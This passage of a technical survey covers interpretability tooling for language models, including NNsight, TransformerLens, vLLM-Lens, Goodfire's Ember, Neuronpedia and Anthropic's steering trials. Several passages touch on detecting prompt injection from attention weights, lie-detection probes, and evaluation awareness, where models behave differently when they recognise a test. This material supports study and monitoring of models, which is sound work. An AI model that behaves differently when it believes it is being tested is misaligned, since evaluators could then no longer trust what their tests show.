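The same page marks the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as "warm". Presumably hot models are already loaded and warm ones have to be loaded on request. NDIF could hardly keep every large model loaded, since Llama 3.1 405B alone needs about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The first user of a warm model would then have to wait for it to load, without the preloading that made NDIF fast in the benchmarks.

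In September 2025, NDIF (2025) recruited users for a trial of "hot-swapping" and announced that a future release would let them deploy any model from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open-weight models. NDIF now offers deployment on demand, including of checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), according to its page *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. The page's examples include the language model gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. All the models named in these two sources have open weights, and none is a frontier model by the standards of late 2026.

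NDIF reports more than 110 published papers, over 100 universities and labs, and a chat community of more than 1,200 members. The paper count covers both NDIF and NNsight, and many NNsight users run it on their own machines, so the count does not measure how much research depends on the hosted models.

NDIF's sign-up page, *Get Started*, describes the models as open for public use with a free key. But NDIF's *The Fabric* says the publicly funded machines are for education and research users with a U.S. affiliation or collaborator, so a researcher elsewhere could qualify through an American collaborator. *Remote Execution*, the documentation for a separate research tool called lmprobe, says access is limited to people based in the United States. Anyone can use the NNsight software on their own hardware.

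A team at Northeastern University in Boston develops NDIF with a grant from the U.S. National Science Foundation. A consortium of 63 universities and colleges helps build NDIF's user community and runs training with the team.

### From graphs to Python code

NNsight has changed a lot since the benchmarks. Its PyPI page lists version 0.8.4, with a signature verified in November 2026, and says researchers write ordinary Python that runs interleaved with the model. The library also supports vLLM, a program for serving language models quickly. According to NNsight's developer guide, the library intercepts the tracing block before Python runs it, extracts and compiles the code, and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code accesses a layer's output, it waits until the model has computed it, and can then read or change the real value before the model continues.

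An experiment can now include steps that depend on values computed during the run. For example, it could change layer 10 only if a detector at layer 5 gives a high reading. This was awkward with placeholders because the reading did not exist yet when Python recorded the steps.

The rule against cycles has become a rule that the researcher must request values in the order the model computes them. NDIF's *Releases* (2026) mentions a new warning in the documentation about requesting them out of order.

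Strong but indirect evidence suggests that remote requests now contain Python code as well. NNsight's change notes describe a serialization system modeled on pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects, with a component called CustomCloudUnpickler to unpack them. Its technical documentation has a section on a whitelist of Python modules for remote execution. Such a list would have little purpose if the server accepted only a fixed set of graph operations.

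This weakens the original argument that co-tenancy is safe. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrasted their graph with Garçon's arbitrary code, which they considered unsafe to run on a shared model. A server that receives a graph can check every step against a list of permitted operations before running any of them. If it receives a Python program, it also has to control what the program does while it runs.

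Unpacking the request is itself risky. The documentation of osBrain, an unrelated Python library, warns that unpacking arbitrary data with pickle or similar tools can let an attacker run any code, and recommends using the library only on trusted networks or with protected communications. A custom unpacker can reduce the danger by accepting only what is on an approved list.

Submitted code may also accidentally enter an infinite loop or use up a server's memory, as the Software Sustainability Institute, a British organization that supports research software, points out. Malicious code might fill the disk with junk. A whitelist can block modules that open files or network connections, but it can't stop an infinite loop, which needs no module. The host therefore also needs limits on time and memory, and some way to isolate each program.

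Threads in the same process share memory, so code running in a thread beside the model may be able to reach the model's weights or another user's data. The host could isolate each experiment in its own process, but this would add overhead because activations would have to cross between processes every time the experiment read or changed them.

None of this shows that NDIF is unsafe. Its users register for keys and its models are public, so the most likely harms are interrupted service or spoiled results. The host of a closed model would also have to prevent users' programs from copying the weights.

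The switch to Python also makes it harder for other organizations to build a compatible service. In principle, anyone could write software in any programming language to read the JSON graph and carry out its operations. But to run the newer requests, a host would need Python, PyTorch and probably a matching version of NNsight.

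## Can one interface fit models that are built and served differently?

"Return the MLP output at layer 5" is a sensible request for almost any transformer, but software can carry it out only if it knows where that output sits in the model's code. Most open-weight models run in Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face with separate code for each family of models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues made NNsight expose every module (a named part of a PyTorch model) in that code, so an intervention graph can refer to any of them. But the names are whatever the original programmers chose:

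| Model family | Where Hugging Face's code produces the MLP output at layer k |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | `transformer.h[k].mlp` |
| Llama | `model.layers[k].mlp` |
| OPT | `model.decoder.layers[k].fc2` |

OPT has no module for the whole MLP block, so a researcher has to know that the block's output comes from `fc2`, its second matrix.

Even with a correct address, code can read the wrong values because layers return their outputs in different formats. Some return a single tensor, while others return a tuple of several items with the activations first. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that Qwen and Llama layers switched from tuples to tensors in version 4.54 of Transformers, which caused silent bugs in many experiments. Before the switch, code that took the first item got the activations for the whole batch. Afterward, the same code would get only the first prompt's activations, and might not raise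 an error.

Layer numbers are ambiguous too. Hugging Face calls the residual stream between layers "hidden states", and its list of them begins with the vectors that enter the first layer. If layers and list items are both numbered from zero, the stream after layer k is item k + 1, as a comparison in TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* shows. A researcher who asks for "hidden state 5" and one who asks for "the output of layer 5" get different vectors.

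### Three routes to common names

TransformerLens originally rebuilt every supported model inside one common transformer program, so researchers could write an experiment once and run it on any of those models, using the same names for their internal parts. Neel Nanda created the library after he left Anthropic's interpretability team and found the open-source tools frustrating. According to the library's own description, it took its core features from Anthropic's Garçon.

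In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026), the library's primary maintainer, explains that this convenience required a substantial reimplementation of every new architecture, and that any departure from the Hugging Face version could introduce bugs. Support fell behind the models people wanted to study. At the time of version 2.0, the library covered about two dozen model families.

Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps Hugging Face's code and adds a "bridge" on top of it. For each architecture, a contributor writes an adapter that specifies which original modules correspond to the embedding, attention, MLP and normalization parts. The MLP output at layer k then has the same name, `blocks.k.mlp.hook_out`, in every model. The release supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. Larson is working on a tool that uses Claude to draft new adapters.

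The change affected the numbers as well as the names. The old version changed the weights when it loaded a model. For example, it folded part of each normalization step into the next matrix and shifted the output matrix so that the logits averaged zero. In the toy model from the first section, this shift would turn logits of 4, −2 and 1 into 3, −3 and 0, which give the same probabilities. The bridge leaves the weights alone unless the researcher turns on a compatibility mode. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends this mode for some analyses and advises against it for comparisons with Hugging Face. Two researchers can therefore use the same model and address and get different activations.

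Shared names also need exact definitions. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* describes `blocks.i.attn.hook_out` in one place as the residual stream after attention and in another as the attention block's output. For the token "is" in layer 1 of the toy model, the residual stream after attention is (1.5, 1) and the attention block's output is (1.5, 0).

Dumas's library, nnterp, is a thin wrapper around NNsight that renames the original modules. A short dictionary maps GPT-2's `h` to `layers`, for instance, and `attn` to `self_attn`. The original names still work. When a researcher writes `mlps_output[k]`, nnterp returns a tensor even if the original module returns a tuple. Dumas tested the library on more than 50 model variants. For an unfamiliar model, a researcher may need to supply the names of only five parts: the layers, the attention and MLP blocks, the final normalization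 and the output matrix.

This approach preserves the original model's behavior, but changes to Hugging Face's code can break nnterp. To read attention weights, for example, nnterp has to find an intermediate variable inside the attention code, and it may fail if a programmer renames that variable.

In the third approach, researchers describe the intervention in a configuration. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that replaces part of GPT-2's first MLP output with zeros. The configuration specifies layer 0, the component `mlp_output` and the type of intervention, and the call to the model specifies the token and the dimensions. Researchers can save the configuration and share it through Hugging Face. Like the original intervention graph, a configuration is easier for a host to check than Python code.

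pyvene also handles recurrent networks, which apply the same component again and again as they move through a text. An ordinary hook would fire every time. pyvene keeps a counter for each hook and applies the change only at the chosen step.

The drawback is that pyvene includes a limited set of interventions. A researcher who wants a different one has to write a Python class for it, and the host must then run someone else's code again. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that supporting complex interventions makes the library less efficient, and they left scaling to many GPUs for later work.

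All three approaches require someone to map each model family's modules to the common names. TransformerLens's move to a bridge suggests that this mapping is easier to maintain than a second copy of every model. A bridge could also extend to private models. According to the TransformerLens bridge's funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects seek grants, people would be able to adapt an architecture by configuring one file, including in closed environments that don't use models from Hugging Face.

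### Checking against the original

To test an adapter, TransformerLens contributors run the same prompt through the bridge and the Hugging Face model and compare the results. If the logits differ, they check the activations in order, starting from the embeddings, and the error is where the activations first differ. Common mistakes include forgetting that Gemma models rescale their embeddings and omitting a cap that some models place on their logits.

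Small differences between the two versions are normal because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. TransformerLens gives typical limits for the largest difference. With 32-bit numbers, it is usually below 0.00005, and 0.0001 or more is suspicious. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models, differences up to about 0.01 can be noise.

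Repeating the run with 64-bit numbers can show whether a difference comes from rounding or a bug. A difference caused by rounding should shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, while one caused by an error in the formula will stay the same.

TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module* describes several further phases of the library's test suite, including comparisons with the old reimplementation, with and without weight processing, and a check in which GPT-2 Medium scores the quality of the generated text.

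nnterp runs quicker tests whenever it loads a model. They check that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention weights sum to 1, that interventions affect the output and that skipping a layer does not break the order of the computation. Dumas says they caught the tuple bug on the first day, but calls them sanity checks that offer no formal guarantee.

These tests compare a wrapper with Hugging Face's code, usually with the simplest attention method and high precision. Commercial services use faster programs, which can produce slightly different activations for the same weights. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms warns that such mismatches can cause a class of bugs when people train a component on Hugging Face's activations and then use it on vLLM's. An interface to a deployed model would therefore need to be tested against the program that serves the model.

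### Where models stop matching the common picture

Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for any one token, according to its model card. In 60 of its 61 layers, the router picks 8 of 384 experts, and one additional shared expert always runs.

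"The MLP output at layer k" still has meaning in such a model, since the chosen experts' outputs combine into one vector. But "neuron 394 at layer 16" is ambiguous because it leaves out the expert. About 98% of the routed experts do not run for a given token, so most neurons in the layer have no value to read.

Routing also magnifies rounding errors. Suppose the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts score 0.5001 and 0.5000. An error of 0.0002 can swap them, sending the token through different weights. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports tests of Mixtral at 16-bit precision in which the absolute error in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. The router's scores would help researchers spot such swaps, but nnterp still listed access to them as future work in 2025.

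Attention varies even more. An attention head usually compares a token's query with earlier tokens' keys to get weights, then applies those weights to the tokens' values. DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking use multi-head latent attention, which stores the keys and values together in compressed form to save memory. TransformerLens does not offer its usual separate query, key and value inputs for DeepSeek's version, because the compressed form can't be split cleanly into them.

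Mamba models, a type of state-space model, carry information forward in a running state and have no attention heads. Hybrid models combine state-space layers with attention layers. TransformerLens can read several internal values of Mamba models and reproduces Hugging Face's output bit for bit. But its main verification suite excludes them because its tests rely on transformer components. Larson calls the support for Mamba and hybrid models in version 3.0 a rough proof of concept.

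Even among ordinary transformers, a term like "MLP output" can refer to different vectors. Many models normalize the input to each block, but OLMo 2 normalizes the output before adding it to the residual stream. The vector that leaves its MLP block therefore differs from the one added to the stream.

### Values that the fast version never stores

Some of the values in a model's equations are never stored in the computer's memory. Attention weights are the main example. For a prompt of n tokens, each head's weights form an n-by-n table, which takes up a lot of space. FlashAttention and similar fused kernels (GPU programs that combine several steps) compute attention's output without storing the whole table. Project DMX's *Beyond Hidden States* notes that neither vLLM's built-in extraction feature nor DMX's own more extensive capture system, DMI, can read the table without changing how the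 model computes attention.

A host can switch to slower "eager" attention, which does store the table of attention weights. Another option is to save the queries and keys and recompute the weights afterward. *vLLM Hook* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that does this. In one example, the plug-in looks for prompt injection, hidden text that tries to make a model ignore its instructions. It measures how much attention selected heads give to the original instructions, and a low score is a possible sign of injection. Recomputing lets researchers read the weights but not run experiments that change them, because the model has already used them by then.

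The example also shows the limits of a common file format. The configuration for IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite model lists 41 attention heads by layer and number. Another model could use the same format, but someone would have to identify separately which of its heads matter.

Inference engines (serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang) also use CUDA graphs, which are pre-recorded sequences of GPU operations the engine can replay quickly. Ordinary PyTorch hooks don't run during a replay. The new version of vLLM Hook builds the reading and steering steps into the recording. Ko and colleagues say this adds only a small delay during text generation, but give no measurement.

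Quantization stores weights or activations with fewer bits to save memory. It leaves the residual stream in place but slightly changes the values in it, so a probe or steering vector from a high-precision copy may work less well on the served version. In April 2026, the TransformerLens bridge had no tested support for quantized models or for models split across several GPUs. TransformerLens' later documentation, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, lists settings for splitting a model across devices.

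Splitting a model across GPUs affects what an interface can easily read. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every large matrix and computes part of each result. Suppose the neurons in the toy model's layer 1 MLP block were split between two GPUs, with one contributing (0.3, 0) and the other (0.2, 0). The block's output is the sum, (0.5, 0). The GPUs have to add their parts together before the next block can start, and afterward each has a full copy of the residual stream. An interface can read the stream from either GPU, but the values of individual neurons remain divided between them.

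### vLLM-Lens and the shared batch

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, released vLLM-Lens, a plug-in that adds reading and steering to vLLM. Its developers wanted to study the largest open-weight models, partly because colleagues had found signs of evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5 that did not appear in smaller models.

A researcher uses the plug-in by adding a field to an ordinary text request. The vLLM-Lens package description, *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, shows two such fields. `output_residual_stream` takes the layer numbers at which to return the residual stream. `apply_steering_vectors` takes a vector, a strength, and the layers and token positions where the plug-in should add the vector.

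The main difficulty is that vLLM joins the tokens of all current requests into one list and runs them through the model together. Suppose request A has five tokens in the current step, B has three and C has one. The engine sends nine rows through the model and keeps a list of boundaries, 0, 5, 8 and 9, along with the order of the requests. vLLM-Lens uses these boundaries to find that B's tokens are in rows 5, 6 and 7, counting from zero. If B specifies steering, the plug-in adds the vector to those three rows only, so the results for A and C don't change.

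The list changes at every step as requests arrive and finish, so the plug-in repeats the lookup each time. With tensor parallelism, the plug-in steers on every GPU, since all of them need the altered stream, but reads activations from only one. It then moves the activations to main memory, compresses them without loss and attaches them to the reply. Several users' experiments can therefore share a single run of the model, whereas in the published version of NDIF they took turns.

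The developers tested the plug-in's speed on OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model. Each tool generated 1,000 replies to prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and recorded the residual stream at one layer for every token. For tools without automatic batching, the developers started with batches of 512 prompts and halved the batch size until the run fit in GPU memory.

| Comparison on a single GPU | Result for vLLM-Lens |
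|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | 8.1 times as fast |
| NNsight 0.6.3 running on vLLM | 10.6 times as fast |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 times as fast |
| Plain vLLM, with no activations recorded | About 20% slower |

Most of the plug-in's speed advantage over Hugging Face comes from vLLM, since plain vLLM would be about ten times as fast as Hugging Face on these figures. The plug-in loses only about a fifth of that speed.

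The comparison with NNsight is already out of date, because the developers also tested an unreleased version that matched vLLM-Lens's speed on one GPU, though it took 1.9 times as long on four. They caution that they tuned their plug-in on the same computing cluster they used for the benchmark and did not test NNsight's remote execution. They also think the benchmark may understate the benefit in real audits, which often mix steering, probes and ordinary questions in one batch.

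A second test used larger models. The developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing samples, with four Nvidia H100 GPUs in each machine:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | GPUs used | Minutes and seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT-OSS | 120 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM-5 (8-bit) | 745 | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 |

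A complete probe evaluation of a trillion-parameter model took less than five minutes and used a little over one GPU-hour. The table has no figures for rival tools because NNsight ran out of memory when the developers tried it on several machines. The times do not show whether the probes detected lies equally well in all five models.

vLLM-Lens gets this speed by doing less. It works only with the residual stream, and a researcher who wants the output of a single attention head has to edit the plug-in's source code. The developers recommend NNsight or TransformerLens for such work.

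### How much data a read request produces

The size of a residual-stream recording is easy to calculate:

bytes = hidden size × bytes per number × layers × tokens

The hidden size is the number of values in the stream for each token. For *Kimi K2 Thinking* it is 7,168. At two bytes per value, one layer produces 14,336 bytes per token, and all 61 layers together produce 874,496 bytes.

| Recording from Kimi K2 Thinking | One layer | All 61 layers |
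|---|---|---|
| One token | 14 kilobytes | 874 kilobytes |
| A prompt of 8,000 tokens | 115 megabytes | 7.0 gigabytes |
| 3 billion tokens | 43 terabytes | 2.6 petabytes |

Goodfire, an interpretability company, actually made the one-layer recording of 3 billion tokens to train a sparse autoencoder on the model. Tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model, but this one needed far more. According to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the recording took up about 33 terabytes after compression. That is roughly three-quarters of the calculated size.

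Goodfire modified the inference engine SGLang to record the residual stream after the MLP block, where the GPUs have already combined their partial results. Its engineers did not need the model to generate text, so they fed it existing text. SGLang can process existing tokens in parallel but has to generate new ones one after another. The engineers also did without CUDA graphs, which mainly speed up text generation.

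Copying activations out of the GPU could easily slow the model down, so Goodfire's software first copies them to a reserved area of GPU memory, which is quick, and lets the model continue. One background process then moves them to the computer's main memory, and a second writes them to disk. SGLang cuts long documents into chunks and mixes chunks from different documents, so the second process also labels every activation with its document and position. Without these labels, nobody could match the activations to their text.

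A machine with eight GPUs handled 14,000 tokens per second. At that rate, ten machines need about six hours, or 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method would have taken nearly a week on the same hardware. The company then used the autoencoder's features to steer the model's chain of thought during generation. Goodfire gives examples but no measure of how well the features work, so the project is better evidence for the recording method than for the quality of the features.

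Few researchers need activations for 3 billion tokens, but even ordinary requests can produce too much data to send back easily. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of Qwen3-8B produce 268 megabytes of activations for a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, and considers this too much to return in the body of a reply. vLLM's own feature writes the data to disk and returns the file's location. vLLM-Lens includes the activations in the reply as encoded text, which makes them about a third larger. This method suits a few layers and short prompts better than a full recording.

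In Project DMX's comparison of its own system with vLLM's feature on Qwen3-4B, recording queries, keys, values, MLP inputs and outputs, and other quantities produced about 13 times as much data as recording the residual stream alone. Running the analysis on the server, as NDIF does, avoids most of the data transfer. If a probe returns one four-byte score per token, the 8,000-token prompt yields 32 kilobytes instead of 115 megabytes.

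vLLM's maintainers did not add their feature mainly for interpretability. They needed activations to train small draft models, which guess the next few tokens so that the large model only has to check them. This gives companies a commercial reason to maintain read access in their engines. The feature reflects that purpose, though. It saves activations only for the prompt, it works on a single machine, and in the published example the operator chooses the layers when starting the server. An outside researcher would want to choose layers with each request and see what happens while the model writes.

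### The portable core

Two operations work today across very different models and on fast inference engines: reading the residual stream at chosen layers and tokens, and adding a vector to it there. TransformerLens, nnterp and pyvene support both on the original code, and vLLM-Lens and vLLM Hook support both on vLLM. The strongest evidence that reading works across models is the probe evaluation above, which used the same plug-in on five models from five developers.

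This core also lets a researcher replace a vector, by reading the old value and adding the difference. In the toy model, a researcher could read (2, 1) after layer 1, add (−4, 0) in a second run and get (−2, 1), the same edit as in the first section. Activation patching works the same way, with the new value read from another prompt. The bias audit by Cyberey and colleagues can also be done with this core if it only changes tokens in the prompt, because the researcher can compute each correction from a first run.

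The trick is less reliable while the model is generating text, because the researcher can't read each new token's activation in advance. In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding difference between the two runs may also change the activation slightly. A dedicated "replace" request would avoid both problems, and hosts could easily support one because their software already accesses the stream when it adds a vector.

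Other operations are less portable:

| Operation | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Read or change the output of an attention or MLP block | Needs a mapping for each model family, and vLLM-Lens does not offer it |
| Read or change one neuron | Experts may not run, and neurons may sit on different GPUs |
| Read attention weights | Fused kernels do not store them, and Mamba layers have none |
| Change attention weights | Requires slower attention code |
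| Compute gradients | Neither vLLM plug-in offers them, as engines are built to run models forward only |

If the core let researchers read a model's internals but not change them, it would be smaller still but much less useful. Wu and colleagues looked for where Pythia-6.9B, an open-weight model, represents the gender of a name. A simple probe predicted the right pronoun with 100% accuracy from almost every location they tested. An intervention trained to change the pronoun worked at far fewer locations, so most of the places where the probe succeeded evidently had little effect on the model's answer.

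A portable request would have to state the exact model version and its precision, whether layer numbers start from zero, whether the reading comes before or after the layer, and whether it covers the prompt, the generated text or both. Even if two models accept the same request, their measurements may not be comparable. For a closed model, the developer would have to map the request to the model's modules and run the equivalence tests, because outsiders have neither the module names nor a reference copy to compare with.

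## What do feature-steering interfaces offer, and what became of the commercial ones?

Researchers can add a vector to the residual stream of almost any transformer, but they first need a vector that represents a known concept. A feature-steering interface supplies one from a catalogue of labeled concepts. Goodfire, the company that recorded Kimi K2 Thinking's activations, sold a public one called Ember and announced its deprecation in February 2026. Anthropic let some developers try feature steering on Claude but does not appear to have opened it to everyone.

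### From an activation to features and back

The catalogue usually comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and calculates a strength for every feature in its dictionary. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from those strengths:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f is the list of feature strengths, x̂ is the rebuilt activation, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds the results.

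The dictionary typically has many more features than x has numbers. The idea is that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, and the SAE separates them. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* calls this largely an intuition and says that, apart from the success of SAEs themselves, there is limited evidence for it outside toy models.

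During training, the SAE adjusts its numbers to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖f‖₁

The first term grows when the decoder rebuilds x badly. The second is the sum of the strengths times a constant β, and it pushes most strengths to zero. With a larger β, fewer features are active at once, but the reconstruction tends to be worse.

Since x̂ never matches x exactly, Goodfire keeps the leftover, ε = x − x̂, and adds it back after changing the strengths. If only feature i changes, from f(i) to a new value f′(i), everything else cancels out:

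x′ = x + (f′(i) − f(i)) d(i)

where d(i) is the feature's direction. Steering therefore amounts to adding a multiple of that direction.

Suppose the activation is (1.0, 0.5, −0.5) and the feature's direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. For simplicity, let the feature's current strength be the projection of the activation onto the direction, which is 1.0 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. Raising the strength to 2.0 means adding 1.8 times the direction, or (1.08, 0, 1.44), which gives a new activation of (2.08, 0.5, 0.94).

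A real encoder has its own weights and bias, so the strength it outputs can differ from the projection. If the bias pushed the 0.2 below zero, the SAE would output a strength of zero, and the host would add the full 2.0 times the direction to get (2.2, 0.5, 1.1).

### What an Ember user could request

Goodfire launched Ember on December 23, 2024, for the open-weight models Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its early users included Apollo Research and the Japanese company Rakuten.

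According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, a user could search for features by meaning or compare two sets of conversations to find the features that distinguish them. In Auto Steer mode, the user described the desired behavior and Ember selected the features and their strengths.

Users could also inspect a conversation to see its most active features, either overall or at a single token, such as the punchline of a joke. They could export the features' strengths to train a classifier. In a demonstration, Goodfire used three features, including "business expansion", to classify the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy. The company suggested that such classifiers might be faster and cheaper than prompting or fine-tuning, but its announcement included no measurements of speed or cost.

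Goodfire called an edited model a variant, and users could save it as a small JSON file. Edits could depend on which features were active. In Goodfire's example, the model becomes funnier whenever its pirate features are active, and generation stops if those features get too strong.

Ember requests followed OpenAI's format, with one extra field for the edits. Developers could therefore keep their existing software, which made Ember easier to adopt than an interface with its own programming model. But they worked mainly with features that Goodfire had found. A researcher who wanted to change an attention head or compute a gradient needed a tool such as NNsight.

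### Ember's withdrawal

Goodfire has put a notice dated February 2026 at the top of several older posts, including *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*: "Our SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated." The notice does not name Ember, but Ember was the company's API for SAE features. The notice also gives no shutdown date, and software companies sometimes keep deprecated products running for a while without support.

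It gives no reason either. Goodfire now promotes Silico, a platform for training and debugging models that includes an AI agent to run experiments. Its *Build AI models the way you write software* invites customers to request access. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* puts the enterprise price at $1,000 per seat per month and says that Goodfire's staffed research projects can cost millions of dollars. Goodfire plausibly dropped Ember because its business changed. It is less plausible that it lost interest in SAEs, since it was demonstrating SAE steering on Kimi K2 Thinking that same month.

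Part of Ember is still available even though the service has ended. Goodfire released the SAEs behind it in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, so anyone with enough hardware can still run them. But Goodfire's download page for the 70-billion-parameter model's SAE refers readers to the Ember software for the feature labels. Without those labels, a researcher has thousands of numbered directions and no description of what each one represents.

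### Neuronpedia, the non-commercial counterpart

Neuronpedia is a free, open-source website where people can browse, search and steer features. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it, and its funders include Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. Neuronpedia says it has offered an interpretability API since March 2024, nine months before Goodfire announced Ember as the first hosted one.

The site now catalogues more than 50 million features and other vectors. Users can search the labels, or enter a text and see which features respond most strongly. Each feature has a page showing the passages that activate it and the output words it promotes, so users can judge its label. They can also steer with their own vectors.

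In late 2025, Neuronpedia began hosting Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B with automatically written labels, and it added steering soon afterward. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* limited each batch request to four prompts of at most 256 tokens each. That is enough to try out a feature but too little for a long conversation. The site has since moved to faster software, which Lin says lets it raise such limits and host larger models.

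Neuronpedia is also less fragile than a single company's product, because others could rebuild it if it closed. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of the site's code and four terabytes of data. However, Neuronpedia depends on published weights, which limits its use for studying frontier models. It lists about 40 models, from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but no Claude, Gemini or closed GPT models.

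### Anthropic's trials on Claude

In 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet. Its researchers had found a feature in the model that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and they amplified it until the model kept bringing up the bridge. Users could not choose the feature or its strength. The demonstration was online for 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*.

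Anthropic also built a steering API. In the talk *What's new from Anthropic and what's next*, Albert (2024), the company's head of developer relations, described a few beta testers who could find features and set their values. He said only that he hoped to offer the API more widely.

Anthropic's sign-up form for the Beta Steering API offered access to "a subset of Claude's internal features", with documentation and example code. Applicants had to agree not to use the API in products or to get around Claude's ethical training. Anthropic could monitor their requests and end their access at any time, for any reason. These terms might suit a developer who wants to experiment, but a researcher planning a year-long study would need a firmer commitment to continued access.

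Anthropic does not seem to have announced whether the beta has ended or will continue. The company has continued to share interpretability methods for use on open-weight models. It worked with Neuronpedia on natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents them partly as a response to the difficulty of interpreting SAE outputs. Outsiders can try such tools on Neuronpedia, but cannot apply them to Claude.

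### How well does feature steering work?

Anthropic tested its own feature-steering method on Claude 3 Sonnet and reported mixed results in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). The researchers took 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, out of millions in the dictionary, and steered each at strengths from −20 to 20. They measured general knowledge with two benchmarks, including MMLU, and bias with BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. They also asked the model multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

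Steering between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's general knowledge. Accuracy fell sharply beyond that range, and the model could become unusable at the extremes. Within the safe range, many features had the effect their labels suggested. Turning up the "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature increased anti-abortion answers by 50%. A feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered the age bias score by 17% without reducing accuracy on BBQ.

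Steering a feature could have side effects as large as the intended effects. The anti-abortion feature also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Turning up the "gender bias awareness" feature raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%.

Anthropic traced part of the problem to the labels. An automated method had labeled each feature based on the texts that activated it, which does not show what the feature does when someone turns it up. Turning up a feature that responds to discussions of discrimination could make the model more biased, less biased or just more likely to discuss the subject.

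Goodfire noticed similar problems in Llama 3. Some features steered reliably, while similar-looking ones had little or no effect. Strengthening a behavior usually took one feature, but suppressing it often took several, perhaps because the rest of the network restored what the edit had removed. Goodfire had Claude label each feature from examples of text that activated it. Many of the most influential features were active on punctuation or special formatting tokens, and Claude tended to label them as being about those tokens.

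These observations matter for the experiments outside evaluators want to run. If an evaluator turns down a feature labeled "being tested" and the model's behavior stays the same, recognizing a test may not affect that behavior, the label may be wrong, or other features may have compensated for the change.

It is also unclear whether feature steering works better than a good prompt. Goodfire argued in 2024 that steering could produce behavior that prompts could not, and showed that a "conciseness" feature changed the length of replies gradually. But Goodfire was selling the method, and users can also specify a length in a prompt, such as 50 or 100 words. In a small side experiment, Anthropic found that prompts controlled the political answers about as precisely as features did.

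*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark from the Stanford group behind pyvene, compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and simpler ways of finding a steering direction. Prompting steered the models best, fine-tuning came next, and even simple baselines beat the SAEs.

*Steering LLMs?*, a reply published in May 2026, attributed much of the gap to the labels. It chose labels by a different method from Neuronpedia's. With the new labels, SAEs steered about as well as *AxBench*'s version of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices. This large improvement suggests that earlier tests often selected the wrong feature. But prompting had outperformed LoRA in *AxBench*, so the result does not show that SAEs are the best way to control a model.

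Steering can be useful for research even if it doesn't control a model better than prompting does. For example, a prompt that tells a model to ignore signs of a test is itself a sign of a test, whereas steering can reduce the model's representation of a test without changing the prompt. But researchers need to check that the feature means what its label says, because the evidence so far gives little reason to assume it does.

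### Why features are harder to standardize than activations

Engineers are making good progress on common names for activations. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents Neuronpedia's new software, which has 34 standard points for reading and changing activations in architectures from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. If two hosts run the same weights and use the same point, they should return the same numbers apart from rounding. For feature values to match, the hosts must also use the same dictionary, which is a second, separately trained model.

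Different groups and researchers train different dictionaries for the same model. For the Llama 3.1 8B family, Neuronpedia lists dictionaries by EleutherAI, a team at Fudan University and the researcher Andy Arditi, and Goodfire made its own. Feature 1,000 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 1,000 in another. It takes a separate analysis to find out whether two dictionaries, or two models, share a feature.

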